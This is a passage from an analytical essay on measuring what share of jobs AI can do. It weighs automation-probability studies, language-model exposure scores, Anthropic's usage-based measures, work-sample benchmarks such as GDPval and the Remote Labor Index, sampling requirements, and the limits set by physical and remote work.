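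The gap therefore comes from predicting risk from individual survey answers and then counting the people above a high cut-off. Researchers still dispute how much of the fall reflects real differences between workers. The average probability would be a better figure to compare, because it does not depend on how widely the predictions are spread. It would still be weak evidence about what machines can do, since the 9 percent and 47 percent estimates rest on the same 70 labels, and any mistake the workshop made about machines' abilities would affect both.

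### The scores against later employment

Coelli and Borland also checked whether Frey and Osborne's probabilities predict US job growth. Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the others. If there were no real relation, a difference this large would occur by chance about 15 times in 100. The full range of probabilities predicts growth better than this two-group split. An increase in probability from 0 to 1 is associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

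Most of that relation disappears, however, once they control for an older classification, which sorts occupations by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or cognitive. Routine cognitive occupations, mainly office and sales work, grew by about 1 percent over the five years, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. With these groups in the model, the estimated effect of Frey and Osborne's probability shrinks to 2.7 points, and the true effect could easily be zero. The older classification accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in growth between occupations, and the probabilities for about 2 percent.

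Frey and Osborne had already said in their paper that they judged jobs "from a technological capabilities point of view" and that many other factors drive decisions to automate. Five years is also shorter than the decade or two they suggested. Coelli and Borland accept this and test only whether the probabilities have some power of their own to forecast employment. They find that the probabilities mostly do not. But employment depends on adoption and demand as well as feasibility. The number of personal care aides rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million although Frey and Osborne had put them at high risk, and demand for care can grow whatever machines can do. The test is a good reason not to predict job losses from the 47 percent figure, but weak evidence about whether machines could have done the work.

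### Exposure to language models

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock returned to assessing individual tasks. They wrote a rubric for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and had both people and OpenAI's GPT-4 apply it to O\*NET's tasks. The raters judged whether a language model would let a worker do each task in half the time or less at the same quality. In the version of the score called β, which Anthropic later adopted, a task gets 1 if the model alone would save that much time, 0.5 if it would take additional software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.

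(This β has nothing to do with the automated share in growth models, for which economists use the same letter.)

"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least 10 percent of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected. The first figure is easy to confuse with Nilsson's 80 percent, but it counts workers for whom a language model might speed up a tenth of the job, which is far from a machine doing the job as well as they do. Using GPT-4 as a rater makes it cheap to score thousands of tasks. But agreement between GPT-4 and human raters shows only that they apply the rubric similarly, since neither had to complete the tasks.

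A high exposure score therefore doesn't mean that AI can do the job. If a language model exactly halves the time that every task in an occupation takes, each task scores 1 and the occupation has 100 percent exposure, but the same output still requires half the present hours of human work. An employer might cut staff, or keep everyone and get twice as much done. A score of 0.5 can also depend on software that nobody has built yet. The raters gave a 1 to "authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies". A model may well prepare such an authorisation quickly, but that doesn't mean a clinic could leave the decision to it. Estimating coverage from exposure would require testing AI on actual assignments to find out which tasks it can finish without help and to a professional's standard.

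### Observed exposure

Anthropic has tried to make such estimates less speculative by using records of how people use Claude, its family of language models. In March 2026 it introduced a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and her co-authors rated it feasible and Anthropic sees enough work-related use of Claude for it. Use that automates the task gets full weight, and use in which a person works on it with Claude gets half. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighting them by working time, and combines occupations into broad groups, weighting them by employment.

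Observed exposure is far below the theoretical scores. Computer and mathematical occupations have a β score of 94 percent but an observed exposure of 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any single occupation, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers have 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations with an observed exposure of zero, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers. The Oxford workshop had given dishwashers a 1 because its participants were considering machines in general, including robots. Financial analysts are among the most exposed, which weakens one of Coelli and Borland's arguments about accountants, that AI will not take over interpreting financial information.

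Anthropic concludes from the gap between 94 and 33 that AI is "far from reaching its theoretical capability". But part of the gap comes from the scoring. If programmers used Claude for all their tasks but always worked alongside it, their observed exposure would be 50 percent. The measure also excludes tasks that raters considered infeasible in early 2023, so it would not rise if AI became good at them. About 3 percent of observed Claude use falls on such tasks.

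Anthropic compared observed exposure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of exposure, projected growth is 0.6 points lower, while β on its own shows no such relation. This supports the exposure measure only slightly, particularly as Anthropic notes that earlier government projections had little predictive value beyond extending past trends. Anthropic also found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed occupations was about 14 percent lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant result. Like Coelli and Borland's test, these comparisons concern adoption and its effects.

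### What usage logs can show about ability

The measure is part of the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches samples of Claude use to O\*NET tasks. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that 49 percent of jobs had seen AI use for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36 percent in earlier work. The figure was again about 49 percent in the March edition (Anthropic, 2026). The count combines all samples so far, so a task stays in once it has appeared. A flat figure therefore means that few new tasks are appearing, but Claude could still have become much better at the old ones.

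A task can appear in the logs even if Claude often fails at it, so the January edition also estimates "effective AI coverage", the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully. For each task, Anthropic multiplies Claude's success rate by the task's share of working time. This changes the ranking of occupations considerably. Claude covers only two of the nine tasks listed for data entry workers, but they score near the top because one of the two, typing in data from source documents, fills most of their day. Radiologists rise for a similar reason. Microbiologists fall because Claude covers half their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

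Of the usage-based measures, this one comes closest to coverage as defined here, but it has two weaknesses. First, Claude judges whether each conversation succeeded, and Anthropic claims only that such ratings are directionally accurate. Second, users choose which tasks to bring. If they avoid tasks they expect to fail, the success rate will overstate what the model can do across the whole occupation. When a better model arrives, they may bring harder versions of the same task, so the success rate on that task may not rise.

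Human help also affects the measured success rates. In requests that customers' software sends directly to Claude, where Anthropic can see only one exchange at a time, the success rate falls to 50 percent on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chat conversations, a straight-line extrapolation puts the same point at about 19 hours, probably because people break up the work and correct mistakes as they go. Chat logs therefore reflect the combined ability of a person and a model, so they are a poor match for a job-share benchmark, which needs to measure the model's ability alone.

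Estimates also depend on which product the data come from. In the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) reports that the median chat conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work for long stretches by itself, the median session for the same kind of output has one human prompt. Claude Code sessions tend to use stronger models, but they leave more decisions to the AI even when the model is the same. An analyst with only the chat logs would underestimate how much of the writing Claude can do without supervision.

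Repeated, successful, automated use of Claude for a task at work is decent evidence that AI can do the task, but a task's absence from the logs is weak evidence that AI can't. Anthropic had not observed Claude authorising drug refills, for example, and it lists legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checks among the reasons a feasible task may not appear. People may also be doing the task with another company's model. Even a successful conversation may not replace any work. When a conversation is matched to a teacher's task of giving a lecture, it is unclear whether anyone lectured less.

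The June edition adds a survey that asks about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers are higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure, and more than one in three think that within a year AI could handle most or almost all of their tasks. The survey measures something close to coverage, but the sample doesn't represent the workforce well. Computer and mathematical workers are roughly 30 percent of respondents and 4 percent of US employment, and only 12 percent of respondents are women. The answers are also opinions, although workers probably know their own tasks better than the experts at Oxford did.

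### What the task lists leave out

All of these measures inherit the faults of task lists, one of which is that they describe an occupation only by activities that are easy to name. Much of what experienced people contribute is hard to write down or consists of coordinating other people's work. In Anthropic's survey, people with at least 15 years of experience put the share of tasks AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named judgment and awareness of context, and the experienced ones were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. If O\*NET doesn't separately list a skill such as knowing which client needs a phone call today, an AI that lacks it will not score any lower.

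The list also combines tasks done by different people in an occupation, and few individuals do all of them. Anthropic offers this as one reason why respondents report more exposure than its own measure shows. If four of an occupation's ten tasks are exposed, a person who does only those four will truthfully report that AI can do nearly all of their work.

The time weights are less reliable than the formula suggests. O\*NET asks workers how often they perform a task, not how long it takes. Answering a routine e-mail and supervising a ward may both happen daily, but supervising the ward takes far longer. For task durations, Anthropic relies on estimates that Claude produced in earlier research, and errors in those estimates directly affect the coverage score. If the clerks in the opening example spent 40 percent of their time on angry callers and 30 percent on written questions, with the rest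 unchanged, their coverage would be 70 percent instead of 80.

Task lists also go out of date. O\*NET receives continual updates, but a study uses a single version, and Frey and Osborne used the one from 2010. The index of routine work in Coelli and Borland's comparison relies on task descriptions from O\*NET's predecessor, and it has no scores for occupations that emerged after 1970. Those occupations made up only 4 percent of employment in 2013, but they are concentrated in information technology and medicine. New work created by AI, such as checking a model's output, will likewise be missing from any list written before that work existed.

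Ratings go out of date even faster than lists. Frey and Osborne recall that in 2004 two economists considered a left turn against oncoming traffic too complex to reduce to rules. Six years later, Google announced that it had modified several cars to drive themselves.

Finally, O\*NET describes work in the United States. Researchers have nevertheless applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to Japan, South Africa and 40 developing countries, among others, which assumes that a job title means the same tasks everywhere. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) instead uses surveys of what workers do, with statistical predictions where there is no survey, to cover 108 countries and about 89 percent of world employment. It finds that workers in low-income countries have much lower exposure than those in high-income countries, by about 0.8 of the standard deviation among American workers.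 Differences in tasks within the same occupation explain much of this gap. For example, an accounts clerk who keeps a paper ledger has little for a language model to read. The study links most of the variation between countries to computer use at work and to workers' education and skills.

In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, respondents in high-income countries put the share of their tasks that AI could do alone about 10 percentage points lower than respondents elsewhere did. The two findings may be compatible, because the survey covers only people who already use Claude, and in poor countries these are unlikely to include clerks who work with paper ledgers. A worldwide share computed from American task lists would still probably be too high, especially if it weighted workers equally rather than by wage.

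## Testing AI on samples of paid work

Researchers can also test AI directly on samples of paid work, instead of relying on ratings or usage logs. In these work-sample tests, the organisers choose occupations or kinds of work, then collect real or realistic assignments from people who do that work for a living. Each assignment comes with its instructions, its input files and usually the product that the professional delivered. The organisers give AI the same instructions and files, and judges from the field compare its results with the professional's without being told which ones AI made. The organisers then report how often AI's work meets a chosen standard, such as "at least as good as the professional's".

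Such a score closely resembles coverage, and it is based on finished work rather than on raters' expectations, as an exposure score is. But the result depends heavily on how the organisers carry out each step. AI's top scores on three large tests have been 74 percent, 16 percent and about 70 percent.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, *GDPval* includes the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if GPT-4o classed at least 60 percent of its O\*NET tasks as digital.

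Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim. In another, an account manager prices a quote for medical equipment in a spreadsheet. The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok model occasionally referred to itself by name.

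At launch the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6 percent of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the top score in February 2026 as 74 percent, achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. In June, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked the newer Claude Opus 4.8 first, but its version of the test compares models with each other, not with people.

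GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74 percent is the share of comparisons it won or tied, not the share of tasks that AI can do. If graders compared two equally good professionals and 14 percent of the comparisons were ties, each professional would win 43 percent of the time, and so win or tie 57 percent of the time. A machine exactly as good as the professionals would therefore score 57 percent, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher. But a machine could also reach 74 percent by being much better than people at some tasks and very bad at others.

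A deliverable that loses a comparison can still be usable. OpenAI had other experts review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. They rated about 29 percent of them bad or catastrophic, and in another 23 percent of cases they preferred GPT-5's version to the human's. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the human's. GPT-5's win rate was 39 percent, so it lost at most 61 percent of the time, and at most about 18 percent of all its deliverables were unfit for use. If the standard had been fitness for use, GPT-5 would have scored at least about 82 percent.

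Someone still has to find the deliverables that fall short. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts, who took 404 minutes per task on average, but reviewing a deliverable took 109 minutes. If an expert reviews each of GPT-5's attempts and redoes the 61% that fall short, the expected time per task is about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone.

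### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, takes most of its projects from work that freelancers had already sold. The team recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, collected 550 past projects and, after several rounds of review, ended up with 240. One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover that the client supplied. Another is a 3D model of an engagement ring with its stone swapped for one of a different cut. The projects took the professionals an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

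Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's. It passes if most of them think that it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because two evaluators who each rejected 97 percent of deliverables at random would agree 94 percent of the time. The agreement rate will be more informative once AI passes more often, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the work gets more complex.

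When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of projects. It earned only 1.2 percent of the available money ($1,720 of $143,991) because the projects it passed were cheaper than average. Across all the agents, evaluators found that 46 percent of deliverables were of poor quality and 36 percent were incomplete. Common faults included videos cut short, such as one that ran for eight seconds when the client had ordered eight minutes.

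The latest results, from July 2026, are much higher. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, compared with a previous best of 4.2 percent. The newsletter Import AI (2026) first reported 16.1 percent for Fable 5, but Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also has 15.8.

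Some of this rise comes from better test conditions. Agents originally had one hour and a budget of $30 per project. They now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises drafts until it approves them or the budget runs out. The budget is $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The changes are reasonable for finding out what AI can do, but they make it impossible to tell how much of the increase from 2.5 to 15.8 percent is due to the models.

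The budgets also matter for any benchmark with a price condition. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every project and 15.8 percent of the projects were accepted, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with the $633 clients paid on average. Actual spending will be lower, since $150 is a cap, but the full cost would also include sorting good deliverables from bad.

### Language models on O\*NET tasks

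*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested far more kinds of work, though in a much simpler form. It began with O\*NET's 18,786 tasks and used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 on which a language model could save a worker at least 10 percent of the time. GPT-5 turned these into short scenarios that contained all the necessary information, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered each in at most 700 words. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks.

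The judges were people with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it, without knowing that AI had written it. A 7 means the answer is minimally sufficient without edits, an 8 that it matches an average worker's, and a 9 that it is better than that. Across all models, 60 percent of answers got at least a 7, 49.7 percent at least an 8, and 27 percent a 9. The answers therefore score 60 percent by Nilsson's original standard of "acceptably", which is close to a 7, and about 50 percent by the stricter wording he gave Kruel, which is close to an 8.

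The best models did better than this average. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, their success rate at the lowest bar rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Since the newest model in the study dates from August 2025, current models would probably score higher.

The title refers to how progress spreads across tasks of different lengths. If success rates drop steeply as tasks get longer, each better model suddenly makes a new band of tasks possible, like a crashing wave. If they drop gently, ability improves on tasks of all lengths at once, like a rising tide. Mertens and colleagues found a gentle drop, with the expected success rate falling from 60 to about 53 percent when a task is ten times as long. In METR's data, which come mostly from software and research tasks, the same increase in length would lower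 it from 60 to about 34 percent.

The design of the MIT scenarios may help explain the difference. If a task takes a person 25 hours but produces only 700 words, most of that time probably goes into finding information, which the scenarios had already supplied. The word limit can't be the whole explanation, however, because the Center for AI Safety found no drop in performance with length among its freelance projects, which have no such limit.

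Mertens and colleagues also project success rates to 2030, assuming that the odds of success (successes per failure) grow by a constant factor each year. The rise from 60 to 70 percent in five quarters took the odds from 1.5 to 2.33, which is a factor of 1.56, or about 1.42 a year. Six years of growth at that rate from mid-2024 gives odds of 12.5, or a 93 percent success rate. The published projection uses the full data and has success rates on most tasks reaching 88 to 97 percent by 2030 at the lowest bar, and 85 to 96 percent at the quality of an average worker.

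They call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at the recent pace. They doubt that it will, because developers have already increased computing power by several orders of magnitude, further increases may become too expensive, and improvements in algorithms and hardware may be slowing. Progress could also be faster than this, in which case the bound would not hold. The projection also depends on the assumed curve, especially near 100 percent, although a different curve gave similar results.

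Even the top of the projected range would not amount to 80 percent of all work. Of the tasks on O\*NET's list, 62.6 percent passed GPT-4's screen. If AI succeeded on 97 percent of those and failed on all the others, it would do about 61 percent of the list. That count gives every task equal weight, and newer systems that operate software could probably do some of the tasks that GPT-4 screened out. But many of the tasks that passed are only partly text, and the study tested only the text. In *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray quotes Mertens's own warning that the success rates are not the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

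### Why the scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 44 mainly digital occupations | Freelance projects in 23 categories | 6,648 O\*NET tasks with a text component |
| Time a person needs | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | 11 hours on average, median under 3 |
| Output | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | Mostly video, audio, design and 3D models | Up to 700 words of text |
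| Bar | Wins or ties against an expert's work | As good as the freelancer's, and a client would accept it | Usable without edits |
| Early score | 47.6% (2025) | 2.5% (2025) | About 60% (models of spring 2024) |
| Latest score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | Just over 70% (models of summer 2025) |

The evidence is mixed on whether the length of assignments explains the differences in scores. The Remote Labor Index has the longest assignments and the lowest scores, and GDPval win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer. But within the Remote Labor Index, success is flat or even rises slightly with length. Models fail at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham also review APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor with tasks in banking, consulting and law that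 take experts only about two hours. Its top score was 30 percent in February 2026, when the top score on GDPval's seven-hour tasks was 74 percent.

APEX-Agents gives the AI less help finding what it needs than GDPval does. Its tasks come in a cluttered file system, with duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients, whereas GDPval supplies the relevant files and little else. Mercor also revised its tasks to make them harder for models and uses a different grading method, so clutter can't account for the whole gap. OpenAI ran a better controlled comparison by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42 percent of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure in the reference files. GPT-5 then did worse, and struggled especially to work out the missing context. In an ordinary job, part of the work is deciding what the assignment is and which documents matter, but in all three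 tests in the table that part has already been done for the AI.

File formats probably explain most of the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. AI did well there on report writing, sound effects, logos and code for charts. It did badly on projects such as architecture and game development, where a worker has to keep looking at the result and correcting it. The tools may explain some of these poor results. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the agents' Linux machines, so the agents have to use free alternatives.

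The bar for success, by contrast, cannot explain why scores are so much lower on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. A client may accept work that is slightly worse than a professional's, and GPT-5's results show that producing usable work is much easier than winning a comparison with a professional's work. If anything, grading GDPval by whether a client would accept the work would widen the gap.

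All three tests also cover only work that a person can do on a computer, which inflates their scores as measures of human work in general. Even within computer work, they leave out most tasks that involve interacting with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and project management, for example, and GDPval excludes tasks that require communication with others.

### Trying AI on one's own work

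Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) argues that benchmarks in general have these limits. Developers want tests that they can run quickly and often, so they choose tidy tasks with a clear end, and progress on those tasks is a poor guide to progress on messier work. Its main example is GDPval, where GPT-5.2 matched experts within months while AI's effect on the economy stayed small. But the small effect could also mean that employers have been slow to use what AI can do, which weakens the example. The argument needs direct evidence that AI fails at ordinary work, and the article's author later collected some.

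The author chose three tasks that staff at Epoch AI had really done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each, and counted a task as done only if the result was good enough to use. None of them was:

- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.** The model has more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's and some features were missing. The author gave a 10 percent chance of success by the end of 2026 and 50 percent by late 2027.
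- **Writing an article from supplied data.** Claude Opus 4.5 left out graphs, sources and some of the survey questions it was meant to cover. After about forty comments over two rounds, the draft still had so many small errors that the author preferred to start again. The forecast was 5 percent by the end of 2026 and 50 percent by around the start of 2029.
- **Moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites.** This takes a person about two hours. Claude's browser extension had trouble copying and pasting the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to one site but invented the footnotes. The forecast was 10 percent by the end of 2026 and 50 percent by mid-2028.

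The copying task is the most revealing because hardly anyone would think to put it in a benchmark. It requires no expertise, yet AI came nowhere near finishing it. The author also found writing articles easier than building the website, but expected AI to master building the website first. How hard a task seems to people is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to test it.

The trials are very limited evidence about jobs in general because they cover one person's work, and that person chose the tasks, gave the feedback and judged the results, knowing that a machine had produced them. The trials are also already old. The top score on the Remote Labor Index nearly quadrupled between February and July, and the forecasts may look too cautious if someone repeats the trials with current models. Epoch AI proposes that people in many fields run the same exercise on their own regular tasks.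 With enough participants, and some rule to stop them from picking whichever tasks come to mind, this would become a work-sample test of the work people actually do.

### What sample would support "AI does 80 percent of jobs"

Consider first a single occupation. Suppose that an analyst draws 30 assignments at random from the work of paralegals, as many as GDPval has for each occupation in its full set, and AI succeeds on 24 of them. The estimated success rate is *p* = 0.8, and with *n* = 30 assignments its standard error is

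√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.073.

If AI succeeds on 24 of 30 paralegal assignments, the usual 95 percent interval (1.96 standard errors either side) is 80 percent, plus or minus 14 points. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, runs from 63 to 90 percent. So the analyst can't tell whether AI does two-thirds of a paralegal's work or nine-tenths. With five assignments, as in GDPval's graded subset, four successes would be compatible with anything from 38 to 96 percent. Having more experts grade the same five would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks. The analyst would need about 246 assignments to get the margin down to 5 points.

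These errors matter more for a share of jobs than for a share of tasks. A score of 80 percent, averaged over 44 occupations with 30 assignments each, has a margin of error of only about 2 points for those occupations. But to estimate a share of jobs, each occupation has to be judged separately, on just 30 assignments. Suppose AI can do a job if it succeeds on at least 90 percent of the assignments, or 27 out of 30. An AI with a true success rate of 80 percent would get 27 or more by luck about 12 percent of the time. If its true rate were 80 percent in every occupation in the economy, it would meet the standard in none of them, but it would pass the test in about 12 percent.

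The choice of occupations adds further error. GDPval's 44 occupations are the highest-earning digital ones in their sectors, so they don't represent other occupations. To estimate a share of workers, an analyst would draw occupations at random, with each one's chance of selection proportional to its employment. For a share of the wage bill, the chance would be proportional to the occupation's total wages. If 80 percent of 44 occupations drawn this way passed, the margin of error would be about 12 points. A margin of 5 points would again require about 246 occupations.

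That makes roughly 60,000 assignments. Epoch AI estimates that the expert time behind GDPval's 1,320 human deliverables was worth about $700,000. At the same rate, 60,000 would cost around $32 million, not counting review or grading. An AI company or a government could afford that. It could also save a lot by stopping early, since an occupation in which AI fails 25 of the first 30 assignments needs no further testing. Existing tests are far smaller. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, whose results cover models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, has 122 public tasks across 55 sub-industries, or about two per sub-industry. The best model passes 45.9 percent of the tasks, and the fifth-best passes five fewer tasks than the best.

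A larger sample doesn't correct for tasks that are unlike ordinary work. The calculations above assume random draws, which none of these tests use. GDPval's experts wrote tasks that would fit in a self-contained package, the Remote Labor Index dropped more than half of the projects it collected, and GPT-5 wrote the scenarios in the MIT study. In February 2026 the top scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index were 70 points apart, far more than sampling error could produce. It would be better to contact a random sample of workers at random moments and test AI on whatever they were doing. Long tasks would then come up more often than short ones, which would weight the results by working time without relying on O\*NET. Many of the moments would be phone calls and meetings, and the analyst would have to report how many of these could not be turned into tests.

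The judges should be people who would have to use or pay for the work, and they need enough time. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11 minutes deciding whether a project had succeeded. In one of the July examples, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D file would find that the 3D model was crude and untextured. Software cannot yet replace these judges. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built and tuned on older models passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 percent.

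GDPval's expert judges agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time, so some good work will fail no matter who did it. An evaluator can correct for this by having a second professional do each assignment and putting that work through the same blind grading. If the second professional passes 85 percent of the time and AI passes 83, AI is doing about as well as people at those assignments, which is the standard in Nilsson's question. Without that comparison, an analyst might fail AI for missing a standard that human workers miss just as often. Even a sample this good would test assignments one at a time, so it wouldn't show whether AI could be relied on for a whole job.

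## Physical work and the limit of software alone

Much of the work people do is lifting, cleaning, driving and nursing, and software that only reads, writes and operates a computer can do none of it. Such software could do 80 percent of jobs only if people could do at least 80 percent of jobs from a computer, and in the United States the share is probably below half. In Nilsson's printed sample of 22 jobs, at least eight are mainly manual, so such software could do at most 14, or 64 percent.

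### How many jobs people can do from home

The best-known estimate comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), written early in the COVID-19 pandemic to work out how many people could keep working under lockdown. The paper found that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay better than the rest, so they account for 46 percent of wages.

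The estimate relies on two O\*NET surveys that ask workers in nearly 1,000 occupations about their surroundings and activities. Dingel and Neiman excluded every occupation that met any of 15 conditions. An occupation failed, for example, if most respondents worked outdoors every day, if the average respondent used e-mail less than once a month, or if handling objects was very important to the work. They weighted the occupations by employment. All computer and mathematical jobs passed, as did 97 percent of legal jobs and 65 percent of office jobs. Only 5 percent of jobs for healthcare practitioners and technicians passed, and none in construction, food preparation or cleaning.

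Dingel and Neiman call their 37 percent estimate an upper bound because their criteria rule out jobs that clearly can't be done from home, but not jobs that would only be difficult to do there. The method counts 98 percent of teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible while schools were teaching remotely. Excluding all teachers would lower the estimate by about 6 percentage points. The method also counts childcare workers and couriers, although both economists excluded them when they scored occupations by hand. It makes the opposite error with travel agents, whom it wrongly excludes.

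The share would remain far below 80 percent even if every occupation that failed only one condition were counted. These occupations employ about 14 percent of workers, and the condition they most often failed was working directly with the public. Including them would raise the share to 51 percent of jobs and about 58 percent of wages. Dropping the condition on controlling machines, on the grounds that software can do this without a body, would barely change the share, because occupations almost never fail on that condition alone.

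The share of jobs that can be done from home is lower in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other economies and found shares below 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey, compared with more than 40 percent in Sweden and the United Kingdom. Estimates built on American task data, including these, are probably too high for poor countries. Fernando Saltiel used surveys of workers in ten developing economies and found shares between 5 and 23 percent. His figure for Ghana was about 5 percent, compared with 14 percent under the American classification.

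Working from home also isn't quite the same as working from a computer. Other researchers whom Dingel and Neiman cite point out that small family farms could keep running under a stay-at-home order. Counting these farms considerably raises the share of jobs that can be done from home in some poor countries, even though a language model can't do the physical work on them.

### Remote tasks inside other jobs

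Many jobs that nobody could do from home include some work that a computer could handle, such as a nurse's records or a plumber's invoices. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025) therefore looked at individual tasks. It used GPT-4o to label every task in O\*NET as remote or not, with a small random selection checked by hand, and found that people could do about 34 percent of tasks remotely. Only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, and 18 percent had all of their top three.

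The article attributes the gap between 13 and 37 percent to the pandemic, which temporarily lowered people's standards for what counts as doing a job remotely. The gap may also be partly due to 13 percent being a share of occupations and 37 percent a share of workers.

The figure for tasks also limits how many jobs software could do when a job counts at less than full coverage. As shown earlier, the share of tasks equals the area under S(*c*), the share of jobs with coverage of at least *c*. S(*c*) never rises as *c* rises, so *c* × S(*c*) cannot be larger than that area. If 34 percent also holds when tasks are weighted by time and occupations by employment, then

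S(*c*) ≤ 0.34/*c*.

If a job counts only when AI can do 90 percent of its work, software alone could do at most 38 percent of jobs, even if it did every remote task perfectly. For 80 percent of jobs to count, the requirement would have to be 42.5 percent or lower. An AI that did about two-fifths of a nurse's work would then get credit for the whole job, which is surely not what Nilsson meant.

### What automating remote work would add to output

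Software could fall far short of 80 percent of jobs and still transform the economy. Epoch AI estimated what would happen to American output if AI multiplied the supply of remote labour by 100 to 1,000. The answer depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution (σ), here meaning how easily more remote work makes up for a shortage of in-person work. The model is

*Y* = *A*[α*R*^ρ + (1 − α)*N*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ),

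where *Y* is output, *R* is remote labour, *N* is in-person labour, *A* is a scale factor, and α is set from the 34 percent share of remote tasks. The article assumes that about half of the displaced remote workers move to in-person tasks. Output then roughly doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10.

A simplified version of the cautious case, in which *A*, *R* and *N* all start at 1, shows where the doubling comes from. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.34/*R* + 0.66/*N*). As *R* grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and output approaches *N*/0.66. If nobody changes jobs, output rises by at most 52 percent. If half of the remote workers move to in-person work, the number of in-person workers rises from 66 in every 100 to 83, and output can reach 1.9 times its starting level. More than two-fifths of that gain comes from people taking up physical work.

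The article treats the tenfold case as more likely, based on two pieces of evidence. In 2020 about a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. A review of 682 estimates of σ between skilled and unskilled labour found that most were between 1 and 3, with a true value perhaps closer to 4 after correcting for publication bias.

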